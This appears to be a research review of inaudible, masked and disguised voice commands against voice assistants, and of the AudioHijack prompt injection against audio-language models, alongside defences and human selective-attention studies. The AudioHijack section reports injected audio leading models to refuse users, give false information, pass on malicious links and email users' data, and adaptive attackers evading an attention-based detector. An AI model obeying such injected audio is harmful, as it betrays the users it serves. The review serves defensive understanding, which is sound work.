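The attack worked only at short range, with a maximum distance of 2 to 175 centimetres depending on the device. It reached 165 centimetres for an Amazon Echo and less than 40 for most phones. Background noise also made recognition less reliable. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% of the time with street noise.

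Results varied widely between iPhones running Siri. An iPhone 6 Plus could be woken from 2 centimetres but did not carry out a command. Zhang and colleagues concluded that success depended much more on the audio hardware than on the speech-recognition system. If so, replacing the recogniser with a more capable language model would not remove the weakness.

Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, reported higher success at longer distances. An Android phone 3 metres away obeyed the command in all 50 attempts. An Amazon Echo 2 metres away added milk to a shopping list in 40 of 50 attempts. They attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic over its microphone. The effect was reliable in the meeting room where they tested it, but fifty repetitions of one command in one room are little evidence about other rooms or products.

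Increasing the range was difficult. In a second paper, *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) put the limit of earlier attacks on an Echo at 5 feet (about 1.5 metres) and noted that extending the range made the attack audible. Loudspeakers are slightly non-linear too, so at high power they produce difference tones of their own, which people can hear.

### Longer range and newer devices

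Later attacks worked from farther away, though at first they needed bulky equipment and external power. Roy and colleagues' system worked at 7.62 metres, and an extended version of DolphinAttack reached an iPhone X at 19.8 metres. Ning and colleagues then built a portable system and tested it on 12 devices, including an iPhone 14 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. It succeeded 76% of the time on average at 8.85 metres. Walls, windows and curtains remained a serious obstacle because airborne ultrasound weakens greatly when it passes through solid objects.

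Liu and colleagues sent the signal through a solid surface, such as a tabletop, so the attack needed no line of sight. On six phones, including a Samsung S24, the median success rate was above 89.8% for waking the assistant and above 82.8% for carrying out a command. Objects on the table made little difference, but the success rate fell to 50% at 1.1 to 1.6 metres, depending on the material. Neither of these attacks combines long range with the ability to get past barriers.

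An attack also has to go unnoticed after it succeeds. Assistants usually answer aloud or light up a screen, so these studies mostly assume that the owner is away or not paying attention to the device.

Researchers have extended the work to language models. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) moves from short, fixed commands to longer prompts for models that take speech, and *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) includes inaudible commands in its tests of AI agents. A conversational session that stays open would plausibly remove one obstacle to such attacks, since the attacker would not have to imitate a wake word.

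### Defences and their costs

The most direct remedy is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues recommended this in 2017, citing the iPhone 6 Plus as an example. But a redesign does not protect devices already in people's homes, and owners cannot easily alter a microphone sealed inside a chip.

A cover over the microphone can have a similar effect. *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) describes one whose internal cavities absorb ultrasound. The researchers tried it on nine devices, including an iPhone 16 Pro, a Pixel 8 Pro and an Echo Dot, and reproduced three ultrasonic attacks. With the cover on, all attempts failed at the longest distances reported for each attack, and more than 93% of attempts failed at half a metre. The devices still recognised all the genuine commands, which came from 20 volunteers and a speech synthesiser.

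The 93% figure is the share of attempts that failed, so it includes any that would have failed without the cover. The researchers also did most of the tests in a quiet laboratory. The cover may interfere with features that use ultrasound themselves, such as gesture recognition, and somebody has to fit it to the device.

Other defences look for traces of the attack in the recording, since a command that arrives by ultrasound is slightly distorted. In the DolphinAttack study, a simple classifier learned the difference from ten recordings of "Hey Siri" and then labelled all 14 test recordings correctly. This is weak evidence, because a classifier with 90% accuracy would label all 14 correctly nearly a quarter of the time.

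Traces also differ between microphones. *MetaGuardian* (Ning and colleagues) recorded the same attack on five phones and scored three features that an earlier detector had used. One feature varied by 81% between phones, and on three of the five the method mistook the attack for a genuine command. Ning and colleagues were arguing for a rival defence, but *EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) had already reported a similar problem, with a feature that worked on one Samsung phone but failed on two iPhone models. *EarArray* also warns that a sophisticated attacker can remove the traces.

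EarArray, from a team that included several of the DolphinAttack researchers, relies instead on how sound travels. Ultrasound loses energy in air faster than audible sound does and bends less readily around obstacles. A smart speaker therefore casts an acoustic shadow, and the microphones on its far side pick up much less of an ultrasonic command than those facing the source. An ordinary voice reaches all the microphones at more similar levels. EarArray's classifier uses the differences in level and spectrum between microphones to decide whether a command came by ultrasound.

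EarArray detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy in tests that used five commands, recordings from 25 volunteers and synthetic speech. It also identified which of four directions an attack came from, with 97.89% accuracy in the worst direction and 100% in the others. A phone-sized version with three microphones scored above 96.8%. In the hardest simulated evasion test, EarArray caught 85.7% of attacks.

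A detector that is 99% accurate can still inconvenience users. If it wrongly rejected 1% of genuine commands, a household that made 20 requests a day would lose one about every five days.

EarArray's designers describe it as software that needs no new hardware, but they tested it on arrays they built themselves because phones and smart speakers did not give them separate access to each microphone. Their main array had four microphones around its side and one on top. The commercial smart speakers they list have all their microphones on the top surface, where the shadow may be harder to measure. A manufacturer could easily get the separate signals, so the access problem mainly affects outsiders.

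A device can also jam an attack. In a defence designed by Liu and colleagues, the phone continuously plays a high-frequency signal that garbles ultrasonic commands inside the microphone but leaves ordinary speech intact. The defence blocked more than 98% of attempts for each of three attacks, and genuine wake words still worked. Unlike a detector that switches off the microphone, it keeps the assistant available during an attack.

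The drawback of these methods is that they emit ultrasound constantly. The EarArray paper objects that ultrasound can cause headaches and nausea and repel pets. Liu and colleagues use low power and call their signal inaudible, but its frequency is at the edge of the band that the DolphinAttack team avoided because children might hear it.

*Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) mentions putting the device on a soft woven cloth as a much cheaper measure against attacks through a table.

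### Nothing for a listener to analyse

People cannot hear an ultrasonic command, however closely they listen, so they have no onset or pitch by which to sort it into an auditory stream. Human scene analysis therefore offers little guidance here beyond a rule of thumb that an assistant should not obey speech that nobody nearby could have heard.

In the recording, by contrast, the command resembles a voice. It has words, harmonics and onsets, and a program that separates talkers would probably treat it as another talker. Better separation could help the attacker, because street noise cut the success rate on the Apple Watch to 30% and software that removed the noise might raise it again.

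In Bregman's terms, the device can correctly group the parts of the command into a stream and still misidentify their source. To correct that mistake, it needs evidence about the physical source, and a recording from a single microphone may contain very little.

EarArray recovers some of this evidence by comparing the sound at several microphones. This is arguably a form of scene analysis, since listeners also compare the sound at their two ears. But listeners use location mainly to decide which sounds belong together, while EarArray uses the differences between microphones to decide whether the sound could have been ordinary speech. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues proposed another way to recover the evidence, in which a circuit placed before the filter could detect the ultrasound and subtract the false speech it creates.

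This kind of evidence is specific to the type of attack. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026) considers an attacker who plays inaudible low-frequency sound while a user is talking to an audio-language model, and notes that methods for detecting such interference have not been studied enough. EarArray's method would probably not detect this attack, because low-frequency sound bends easily around a device and reaches every side at a similar level.

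These ultrasonic defences also would not stop the coffee advert or a command disguised within audible sound. In EarArray's tests, a voice from an ordinary Bluetooth loudspeaker counted as legitimate.

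## Masked and disguised commands

A command can also hide within the normal range of hearing. Researchers often call such commands "hidden" or "imperceptible", but these words cover three different situations:

- The sound is below the masked threshold, so a person cannot detect it while other sounds are playing.
- A person hears the sound but does not recognise it as speech. It may resemble static or a faulty loudspeaker.
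- A person could recognise the sound as speech but doesn't notice it while listening to something else. This is a matter of selective attention, the subject of the next section.

The differences affect both the risk and the remedy. A listener who hears odd static can at least check the phone, but software that deletes sounds people can't detect would not remove the static.

### Two kinds of masking

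In energetic masking, one sound makes another undetectable because both excite the same part of the ear at the same time. The masked threshold is the lowest level at which a listener can detect the second sound while the first is playing.

Suppose a 1,000-hertz tone plays at 60 decibels. A second tone, at 1,100 hertz and 20 decibels, would be easy to hear alone in a quiet room, where the hearing threshold at that frequency is only a few decibels. The louder tone might raise that threshold to 40 decibels, making the second tone inaudible. If the second tone moved to 4,000 hertz, far from the first, a listener could hear it again at 20 decibels.

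A microphone still records the quiet tone, even though the tone has only 1/10,000 of the power of the loud one. A sufficiently detailed spectrogram shows it as a separate faint line.

Loud sounds also mask faint ones that come shortly afterwards. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) explains that hearing can take a few hundred milliseconds to recover from a loud sound. A much weaker effect masks faint sounds that come just before the loud one.

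Informational masking is difficulty in following a sound that the listener can detect but confuses with other sounds. If two people in a kitchen talk at the same level, each voice is often clearly audible, yet a listener may still attribute one person's words to the other. An extractor fan at that level causes much less confusion because nobody mistakes it for speech. Standard models predict only energetic masking, so they can estimate whether a sound is detectable but not whether anyone would understand it.

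### Heard as noise

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) showed that a phone could obey a sound that most people found hard to understand. The researchers played normal and distorted commands to an Android phone and an iPhone, both using Google's speech recognition, with background noise in the room. These systems are long out of date, as are those in the two 2018 studies described below, so their success rates are now only of historical interest. The comparisons between people and machines are still instructive.

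Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, listened to the clips and typed what they thought they heard. No worker received both versions of the same command. Workers could replay the clips and earned a bonus for each correct answer, so they had a better chance of understanding than somebody who hears a sound once at home. Four of the researchers judged whether each answer meant the same as the command, without knowing which version the worker had heard.

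| Command | Normal: phones | Normal: people | Distorted: phones | Distorted: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 89% | 95% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 69% | 45% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 87% | 40% | 94% |

Over all three distorted commands, the phones were right 60% of the time and people 41%. "Call 911" accounts for much of the human score. The researchers had believed this clip was unintelligible, but people understood it more often than the normal version. Without "Call 911", the phones were right 70% of the time and people 24%.

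A stronger attack relied on full knowledge of one recogniser, the open-source program CMU Sphinx. In a quiet room, Sphinx recognised a distorted command in 82 of 100 trials. People transcribed such commands 377 times, and the researchers judged only one transcription to have the right meaning, compared with 230 of 310 for normal speech. In a follow-up test, people heard a distorted phrase between two ordinary ones, and only 24% tried to transcribe it. Carlini and colleagues concluded that most listeners did not think the distorted phrase was speech.

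The study also examined several defences. A device could beep when it accepts a command, but this helps only if someone is nearby and can still undo the action. It could also issue a spoken challenge that the user must answer. A trained detector identified the distorted commands used in the study's attacks with 99.8% accuracy.

Transcription is a demanding test, however, and may have understated what listeners could hear. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue that people often perceive more than they can report. They made clips with the method behind the Sphinx attack and ran five experiments, each with 100 recruits, in which listeners only had to choose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

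Listeners heard a distorted phrase and the same clip played backwards, and picked out the speech 70.6% of the time. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 41% of cases. They also often chose the word that completed a familiar phrase. They scored 69.8% on trials where they played the clip only once and saw the two options afterwards, so the options could not have told them what to listen for. With spoken sums such as "six minus two", they chose the right answer 64.6% of the time. They did no worse on sums where hearing only "plus" or "minus" would have pointed to the wrong answer.

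These results refute the claim that the sounds were unintelligible. Lepori and Firestone also suggest that people may well know when such an attack is under way, but this is less convincing because they had told their listeners that a robot had hidden English messages in the clips. Even with that warning, listeners who judged single clips labelled 63% of the real phrases as speech, but also 38.5% of the reversed ones. Someone who hears a burst of static in an online video, with no reason to suspect a message, would probably do worse.

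A disguised command is much easier to understand when the listener already knows the words. The demonstration web page for a later attack, described in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019), omits the text of the commands because the audio becomes understandable as soon as a listener knows it. Similarly, many people hear only whistles in sine-wave speech until they expect a sentence. So whether a sound counts as "heard but not as speech" depends partly on the listener, and a researcher who already knows the command is a poor judge of how well it is hidden.

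### Commands in songs

Music is less likely than static to attract attention. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) altered songs so that Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, transcribed commands from them. They also played some of the songs through loudspeakers in a meeting room and recorded them with a phone. Kaldi recovered between 60% and 96% of the words in the commands from these recordings, depending on the loudspeaker and the command.

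In an online survey, 204 people listened to altered songs and answered questions about anything abnormal. Nobody identified any word of a command. But between 15% and 28% of listeners, depending on the genre, noticed something odd in the songs meant for direct input to Kaldi, and about 65% did in the songs meant for loudspeakers. On average, 40% attributed the noise to the loudspeaker or thought it resembled a radio's, while only 2.2% thought it came from the song itself. Most of the loudspeaker versions were therefore not below the masked threshold.

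Each survey participant was supposed to hear 26 clips of about 20 seconds, which would take almost nine minutes, but Yuan and colleagues report that the whole survey took five or six. Many participants probably didn't listen to every clip in full. This somewhat weakens the finding that no one recognised a word, although participants could replay a song, and some did so and still recognised nothing.

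An attack on one recogniser did not always work on another. Two products from the Chinese speech company iFLYTEK accepted two of three commands every time, but DeepSpeech, another open-source recogniser, decoded none correctly. Making the songs more robust to noise also weakened the disguise, as an automatic measure showed them becoming more similar to the spoken command.

One defence transcribed each recording twice, the second time at lower audio quality, and raised an alarm if the two transcripts differed. At one setting, this cut the attack's success to 0% for songs fed directly to Kaldi and 8% for the loudspeaker versions, while the recognition rate for the original input was still 91%. Eisenhofer and colleagues caution that early audio defences of this kind tended to target specific attacks and neglected attackers who adapt to the defence.

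### Below the masked threshold

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, tried to make the changes themselves inaudible. They used the model of masking from MP3 compression, which discards detail that people are unlikely to hear, and tried to confine their changes to that detail. Kaldi transcribed the hidden command in up to 98% of cases. The researchers fed the recordings directly to Kaldi, so this result does not show that the commands would still work when played through a loudspeaker in a room with echoes.

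Twenty-two people, none of them native English speakers, listened to original and altered recordings over headphones in a soundproof chamber and transcribed them. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the altered versions. The only words from the hidden commands in their transcripts were a few short, common ones, such as "is" and "the", which were also in the original sentences.

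Listeners also heard some of the changes without the recording that had masked them, and nobody recognised any speech. The changes were therefore disguised as well as masked, rather than being just a faint voice beneath a louder one.

In a second test, 30 people compared altered recordings of speech, music and birdsong with the originals and rated their quality from 0 to 100. The altered versions usually scored lower. The one exception among the nine comparisons was a recording of birds, whose altered version people often rated about as highly as the original. Many of the changes were evidently above the masked threshold, at least for listeners who could compare them with the original. The study shows most clearly that people didn't hear the command and could still follow the original speech, but it doesn't show that they heard nothing unusual.

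### Why recognisers respond to what people do not hear

Much energetic masking happens in the inner ear, so the brain cannot use the masked sound. A speech recogniser receives the whole recording and is trained only to produce correct transcripts. It can learn to use any faint detail that helps predict the right word, even one that people cannot hear, and ordinary training does not discourage this.

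Eisenhofer and colleagues removed all sound below the masked threshold from a set of ordinary recordings. The word error rate of Kaldi, a speech recogniser, rose from 5.90% to 8.74%, and they infer that it had been relying on sound that people cannot hear. It is also possible that Kaldi made more errors because it had not been trained on recordings with pieces cut out. Both may be true, and either way the recogniser was sensitive to changes that a listener would barely notice.

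Recognisers such as Sphinx also discard detail that people use to recognise a voice, because they reduce each short slice of sound to a small set of numbers. Two sounds can therefore have similar numbers even though people hear one as a clear command and the other as noise. The distorted commands of 2016 exploited this. Removing masked sound would not stop such commands, because they were fully audible to people.

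### Filtering out masked sound

Eisenhofer's team, which included Schönherr, built a version of Kaldi to test whether a recogniser could be safe if it received only what people can hear. This version removed sound below the masked threshold, along with very low and very high frequencies, and the team retrained it on recordings filtered in the same way. Its word error rate was 6.10%, only slightly worse than the original's 5.90%.

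The 2018 attack failed completely against this system because the filter removed the sound in which the command was hidden. When the researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter, the attack succeeded on all 50 test recordings, but its changes now had to be in sound that the hearing model classed as audible.

Stricter filters, which also deleted sound somewhat above the masked threshold, blocked the attack more often. The attack succeeded on 46 of the 50 recordings with a margin of 6 decibels, on 27 with 9 decibels, on two with 12 decibels and on none with 14 decibels. At 14 decibels, the error rate on ordinary speech was 7.83%.

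Eisenhofer and colleagues emphasise that the filter forced the attacker to add an average of 24.33 decibels more noise than the earlier hidden attack needed. That average comes from the 12-decibel margin, so it is based on two successful attacks. With the filter set at the masked threshold, the increase was only about 5 decibels, so most of the protection came from deleting sound that people can hear.

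Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 people online to rate the quality of clean and altered recordings, to check that the attacks had become noticeable. The ratings differed strongly, and the researchers conclude that attacks on the filtered system are clearly perceptible. This is good evidence that people can hear a difference when they compare recordings side by side, but weaker evidence that they would notice one in daily life. The survey also did not test whether people could make out the command. The researchers' ultimate goal is to force attacks to change a recording so much that a listener hears the command too.

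A masking filter is therefore only a partial defense. It can make an undetectable command audible, but the command may still sound like static, and the survey of altered songs suggests that many people would blame the loudspeaker.

The filter could also do more harm in a kitchen than in these tests, which used newspaper sentences read aloud. When the television is louder than the user, parts of the user's request fall below the masked threshold. The filter would delete those parts too, although a machine might have recovered the words.

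### AudioHijack

The attacks described so far changed a transcript. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues published AudioHijack, a prompt injection meant to change what an audio-language model does. An outsider hides the injection in a recording that the user then asks the model about.

The attack requires the internal parameters (weights) of the target model or a close relative, which many developers publish. The attacker must also be able to alter the audio file, but does not need to see or change the user's request. The audio could come from a downloaded video, a participant in an online meeting, or a file that an AI agent fetches by itself. Chen and colleagues did not test phones, smart speakers or other finished devices, so their results do not show that a broadcast from the kitchen television could do the same from across a room.

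Chen and colleagues tested 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour. Averaged over models, the attacks succeeded 79% to 96% of the time on user requests that were not used to prepare the recordings. Outside tool misuse, only SpeechGPT resisted well, with attack success rates of 15% to 42%. The researchers attribute this to its small vocabulary of sound tokens, which gives an attacker fewer options. Two other models, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, sometimes stated the false information and then corrected it.

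The 13 models were fairly small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and some were from 2023. The results do not show how the strongest current models would perform.

The researchers also tested three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI, with recordings they had prepared on their own copies of models.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft: Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral: Voxtral Mini | Mistral: Voxtral Small |
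|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Giving false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passing on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopting a different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

Tool misuse included running searches the user had not asked for, downloading files and emailing the user's information to an outsider. The lower figures for Voxtral Small come from recordings prepared on a different model, Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. For all three agents, the researchers used only recordings that had already worked on their own copies, so an attacker's overall success rate would be lower than the rates in the table. They reported the weaknesses to Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI and supplied examples.

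Chen and colleagues call the attack "imperceptible" in their paper's title, but they used automatic measures and ran no listening tests with people. For speech, the difference between an altered recording and its reference had about 1/850 of the recording's power. Software that predicts listeners' ratings gave a quality score of 3.16 on a scale that ends at about 4.5. However, the reference had already undergone part of the same processing, so neither measure includes the changes made in that step.

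Schönherr and colleagues note that the signal-to-noise ratio does not measure how much noise people perceive. Yuan and colleagues expected from this ratio that nobody would notice their changes, but up to 28% of listeners noticed something. Those changes were larger than AudioHijack's. AudioHijack may well be hard to hear, but whether it is masked, disguised or simply unobtrusive has not been tested.

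Most of the defences that Chen and colleagues tried did little:

- Warning the model about injected instructions, with examples, lowered the success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most misbehaviours.
- Asking the model to check its own answer against the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless answers. It hardly ever caught false refusals, which look like ordinary answers.
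- Hiding parts of the audio from the model and measuring how much its predictions changed was more informative, but even at the best setting about 21% of attacks escaped when the false-alarm rate was equally high.
- Distorting the recording, for example by filtering it, and looking for a change in the model's predictions was not much better than chance.

Chen and colleagues excluded the 2018 style of hiding from their comparison because they considered it easy to remove, citing *Dompteur*. Their own changes do not depend on staying below the masked threshold, so a masking filter based on that threshold would have less to delete. They did not test retraining a model on filtered sound as a defence, so its effect on this attack is unknown.

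The best detector examined attention weights, numbers inside a model that help determine how strongly each part of the input affects the answer. These weights are different from a listener's selective attention. During an attack, the model gave more weight to the altered recording and less to the user's request. The detector caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the attacker knew about the detector and adapted, the detector caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

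Even the better figures could mean many false alarms in practice. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered recordings, these figures mean that the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean ones. If ten of 10,000 recordings were altered, it would catch about nine of them and raise about 190 false alarms.

When the aim was to make a model read the user's calendar and email the contents to someone, the attack succeeded 95% of the time on Ultravox and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% on Voxtral Mini. Voxtral Mini often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, which hindered the attack although it was not designed as a defence against it. Asking for confirmation can protect a user who heard nothing wrong with the recording, provided that the model states plainly what it is about to send and to whom.

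## Selective attention: picking one voice

Somebody deep in conversation in the kitchen may not notice an advert's line "order more coffee" because they are listening to the conversation. The line is loud enough to hear and easy to understand, nothing masks or disguises it, and the listener could easily tell the advert's voice from the others.

Selective attention means processing one source in preference to others. Deutsch and Deutsch (1963), in *Attention*, distinguish it from grouping. When two people talk at once, a listener has to keep the messages separate and then usually deals with only one. Software that separates voices doesn't choose which one to deal with.

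### Cherry's experiments

*Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech, with One and with Two Ears* (Cherry, 1953) introduced the phrase "cocktail party problem." In the first experiments, Cherry recorded one speaker reading two messages and mixed them on a single tape, so listeners could not use location or voice to tell them apart. Listeners had to repeat one message aloud and could replay the tape as often as they liked. They found this very hard and replayed some phrases 10 to 20 times, but they separated the messages almost completely.

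The listeners' few mistakes tended to be plausible in context, and Cherry suggested that they were using their knowledge of which words are likely to follow which. To test the limits of this, Cherry strung 150 clichés, such as "I am happy to be here today", together into two speeches. Listeners could easily guess the next word within a cliché but not which cliché would come next. They picked out whole clichés in roughly equal numbers from both speeches, recognising the words but unable to tell which speech the words belonged to.

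The task became easy when Cherry played one message to each ear. Listeners shadowed one message, repeating it aloud as it played. They spoke in a monotone without realising it, and some had little idea afterwards what the passage was about. Cherry then asked them about the sound in the other ear, which had begun and ended as normal English speech but had sometimes changed in between.

| Sound in the ignored ear | What listeners could report |
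|---|---|
| A man speaking English | That it was speech, but no word or phrase, and not definitely the language |
| A change to a woman's voice | Nearly always noticed |
| A man's speech played backwards | A few noticed "something queer", others thought it normal |
| A steady 400-hertz tone | Always noticed |
| A change from English to German | Not noticed; listeners assumed it was English |

Cherry did not report how many listeners took these tests. The listeners also answered questions afterwards, so they may have heard some words and forgotten them. Later work by the psychologist Donald Broadbent supports this possibility. According to an Open University course, people could report words from the ignored ear if each message was only about three words long.

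One of Cherry's own experiments also suggests that ignored words leave some trace. Cherry played the same passage to both ears, with a long delay between them that he gradually shortened. Nearly all listeners noticed that the two messages were the same, usually when the delay was between six and two seconds. To notice this, they must have registered some of what was played to the ignored ear.

### What happens to ignored words

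In Broadbent's 1958 theory, a filter selects a message by a simple feature, such as its location or pitch, and only that message reaches the stage that recognises words. This saves the nervous system from analysing everything else. The theory also predicts most of the results in Cherry's table. A listener should notice a tone or a change of voice in the ignored ear, but not what anyone says there.

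In *Contextual Cues in Selective Listening* (Treisman, 1960), listeners heard a different passage in each ear and repeated one of them aloud. Partway through, the passages swapped ears. Listeners occasionally followed their passage into the wrong ear for at most a word or two, more often when the passage made the next words easy to predict. A filter set to one ear should have blocked those words, so Treisman proposed that the filter only raises the threshold for recognising them. Most words in the ignored ear would then go unnoticed, but listeners could still recognise a word they were especially ready to hear.

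Deutsch and Deutsch went further, arguing that listeners fully analyse every message, attended or not, and select among them by importance. They compare the selection to finding the tallest boy in a group. Lowering a board over the whole group until it rests on the tallest head is simpler than comparing the boys in pairs, since ten boys make 45 pairs. In their theory, each signal pushes up a shared level according to its importance, and only the highest signal leads to action, memory or awareness. A more important signal can take over at any time.

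This account predicts that the meaning of ignored words will matter even when listeners can't report them. Deutsch and Deutsch cite an experiment in which an unwanted message interfered more if its content resembled that of the wanted one. In another, a meaningful sequence alternated between the ears, and people reported that sequence instead of what either ear had received. The theory also predicts that people will mistake similar sounds for important ones, much as a voice assistant can activate when it picks up a phrase that resembles its wake word.

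The debate is unresolved, but recordings of brain activity provide some evidence. Teoh, Ahmed and Lalor (2022), in *Attention Differentially Affects Acoustic and Phonetic Feature Encoding in a Multispeaker Environment*, played two Sherlock Holmes stories at once to 14 people, who attended to one of them, and recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG). They then tried to predict the EEG from each story. Acoustic detail improved the predictions for both stories, but information about categories of speech sound, such as whether a consonant uses both lips, improved them only for the attended story. Listeners correctly answered 73% of questions about the attended story and 27% about the ignored one, where guessing would give 25%.

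These results fit Broadbent's or Treisman's theory better than the view that listeners fully analyse every message. They are not decisive, because scalp recordings are noisy and an average over long stories could miss an occasional recognised word. In some comparisons, the evidence that speech categories made no difference for the ignored story was also inconclusive.

### Hearing one's own name

The best-known exception to the rule that ignored words go unnoticed is the listener's own name. Moray (1959) introduced the classic test in *Attention in Dichotic Listening*. Listeners showed no detectable memory of ordinary words played to the ignored ear, even when a short list was repeated many times. Telling them to listen for numbers did not help them recall numbers from that ear either. But they often noticed their own names. According to Vaia's study guide *Auditory attention*, they heard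 20 of 39 instructions that included their name and only 4 of 36 that did not.

About a third of listeners noticed their name in Moray's experiment and in a 1995 replication by Wood and Cowan. In a preregistered 2021 replication by Jan Philipp Röer and Nelson Cowan, 29% of participants noticed their name. Those who did made more shadowing errors around that moment, so the name apparently drew attention away from the task. Participants rarely noticed words that were merely unexpected in their sentences, and such words did not cause extra errors.

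Surprise is therefore not enough to capture attention, and emotional content may not be either. PsyPost's *The human brain nonconsciously filters out negative spoken words when distracted* describes experiments in which distracted people noticed neutral words more often than negative ones. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which people automatically notice important words, unless "important" means something narrower than "emotional".

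The proportion of people who notice their name varies a lot between studies. *Acute alcohol intoxication and the cocktail party problem* found that 52% of 81 people noticed, and drinking made no difference. In *Are They Calling My Name?*, an EEG study in which people listened to one of two stories, all but one participant noticed. Participants apparently had several chances to hear their name, since the researchers asked how many times it had occurred.

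Researchers also disagree about who notices their name in the ignored voice. Andrew Conway and colleagues reported in 2001 that people with low working-memory capacity, who can hold less information in mind during a task, were more likely to hear it. Röer and Cowan found the same. The usual explanation is that they are worse at blocking distractions. But the opposite result would also make sense, because people with more capacity might be able to monitor the ignored voice while shadowing the other. Röer, Guitard and colleagues make a similar point in *The Cocktail Party Effect in Children*. Children might notice their names less often than adults because their attention has a narrower scope, or more often because they control it less well.

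The alcohol study found no effect of working memory. But it split participants at the median, while the studies that found an effect compared the top and bottom quarters. Comparing extremes makes a real difference easier to detect, but also makes it look larger than it is among people in general.

A listener who notices a name may still follow the wrong voice afterwards. The Psychonomic Society's *News from the Cocktail Circuit* describes a task in which several people talk at once and the listener must obey whoever uses a particular call sign. People easily hear the call sign but often carry out someone else's instruction. They do much better if the call sign comes from a particular location, and worse if the talkers are the same gender. A familiar voice, such as a spouse's, also helps. An assistant makes much the same mistake if it hears its wake word from the user and then acts on an advert.

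### Inattentional deafness

People can miss an unexpected voice for a surprisingly long time. For *Gorillas we have missed* (2012), Dalton and Fraenkel used a dummy head with a microphone in each ear to record a 69-second scene in which two women wrapped a present and two men prepared food. About halfway through, another man walked past, repeating "I'm a gorilla" for 19 seconds. Participants listened over headphones, following either the women's conversation or the men's, and then answered questions about anything unusual.

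Of the 20 people who followed the men, 18 reported the gorilla. Only six of the 20 who followed the women did, and two more noticed an extra voice but not the gorilla. The other 12 noticed nothing unusual until they heard the recording again and listened for it. Dalton and Fraenkel excluded the one person who missed the gorilla on this second hearing, so the 40 people counted here all heard it.

In that scene the gorilla had a man's voice and was on the men's side of the room, so either cue might explain the difference. In a second experiment with 40 new listeners, Dalton and Fraenkel moved him to the women's side. He now walked through the women's conversation, yet only 9 of the 20 people following it (45%) noticed him, compared with 65% of those following the men. Both voice and location seem to matter.

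The groups were small. In the first experiment, 14 of 20 people failed to report the gorilla, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 85%. Dalton and Fraenkel leave open whether listeners had grouped the gorilla as a separate stream or merged him with the other men. Music can produce a similar effect. *The dual system model of distraction*, a review, describes a study in which people without musical training counted drum beats, and only one of them noticed an electric guitar solo in the last 20 seconds. More than half of those who did not have to count mentioned it.

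These experiments suggest that people in the room may well miss a suspicious command even if it is perfectly audible, particularly if they are busy talking to the assistant. Relying on them to notice and intervene is therefore a weak safeguard against unintended instructions.

### A network that follows a chosen voice

*Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures of human selective listening* (Griffith, Hess and McDermott, 2026) presents a working model of this ability. The model is based on recordings of brain cells, which show that when an animal or a person attends to a feature, such as a high pitch, the cells that respond to it become more active, as if something had multiplied their response. Griffith and colleagues asked whether such multiplication is enough to produce human-like listening.

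Their artificial neural network first receives a cue, a two-second clip of one person's voice that indicates what the voice sounds like and where it comes from. It then receives a two-second mixture in which the same person says something else while other sounds play. It must choose, from 800 words, the one that person says at the midpoint of the mixture.

Selection works as follows:

1. The network processes the cue and averages the activity of each feature over time. Call this average c.
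2. An S-shaped curve turns c into a gain g(c), which is high for features that were strong in the cue and low for the rest.
3. While the mixture plays, the network multiplies each feature's activity m by its gain, giving g(c) × m.
4. The next stage normalises the results, so that what matters is how strong each feature is relative to the others.

In *How the brain handles the “cocktail party problem”* (MIT News), Griffith gave the example of a low-pitched cue. Suppose the cue produces a gain of 0.9 for a low-pitch feature and 0.2 for a high-pitch one. If the mixture excites both features to a level of 10, the gains reduce them to 9 and 2. The high voice still influences the answer, but much less. This is closer to Treisman's raised thresholds than to Broadbent's barrier.

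The network repeats the same steps at every stage. Griffith and colleagues trained ten versions of it on about four million simulated scenes with different rooms, positions and levels. They rewarded only correct words and did not train the network to imitate people.

#### Where it matched people

The network nevertheless behaved much like human listeners. In the largest experiment, with 195 people, the network and the listeners both did worse when the competing talker was the same sex as the target, and better when the competitor spoke Mandarin instead of English. Both sometimes reported the competitor's word, more often when the competitor was louder or the same sex as the target. Since the network had learned to do the task as well as it could, Griffith and colleagues suggest that some human errors are unavoidable when two voices have similar features.

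Overlapping whispers were another shared weakness. People and the network could understand one whispered voice, but did much worse with two at once. A whisper has no harmonics, so one of the main grouping cues is missing.

Spatial separation also helped both people and the network, even when it was an illusion. If a competing voice comes from the same loudspeaker as the target, playing a copy of the competing voice from a second loudspeaker a few milliseconds earlier makes people hear that voice as coming from the second loudspeaker. Although the copy adds distracting sound to the room, both people and the network followed the target better.

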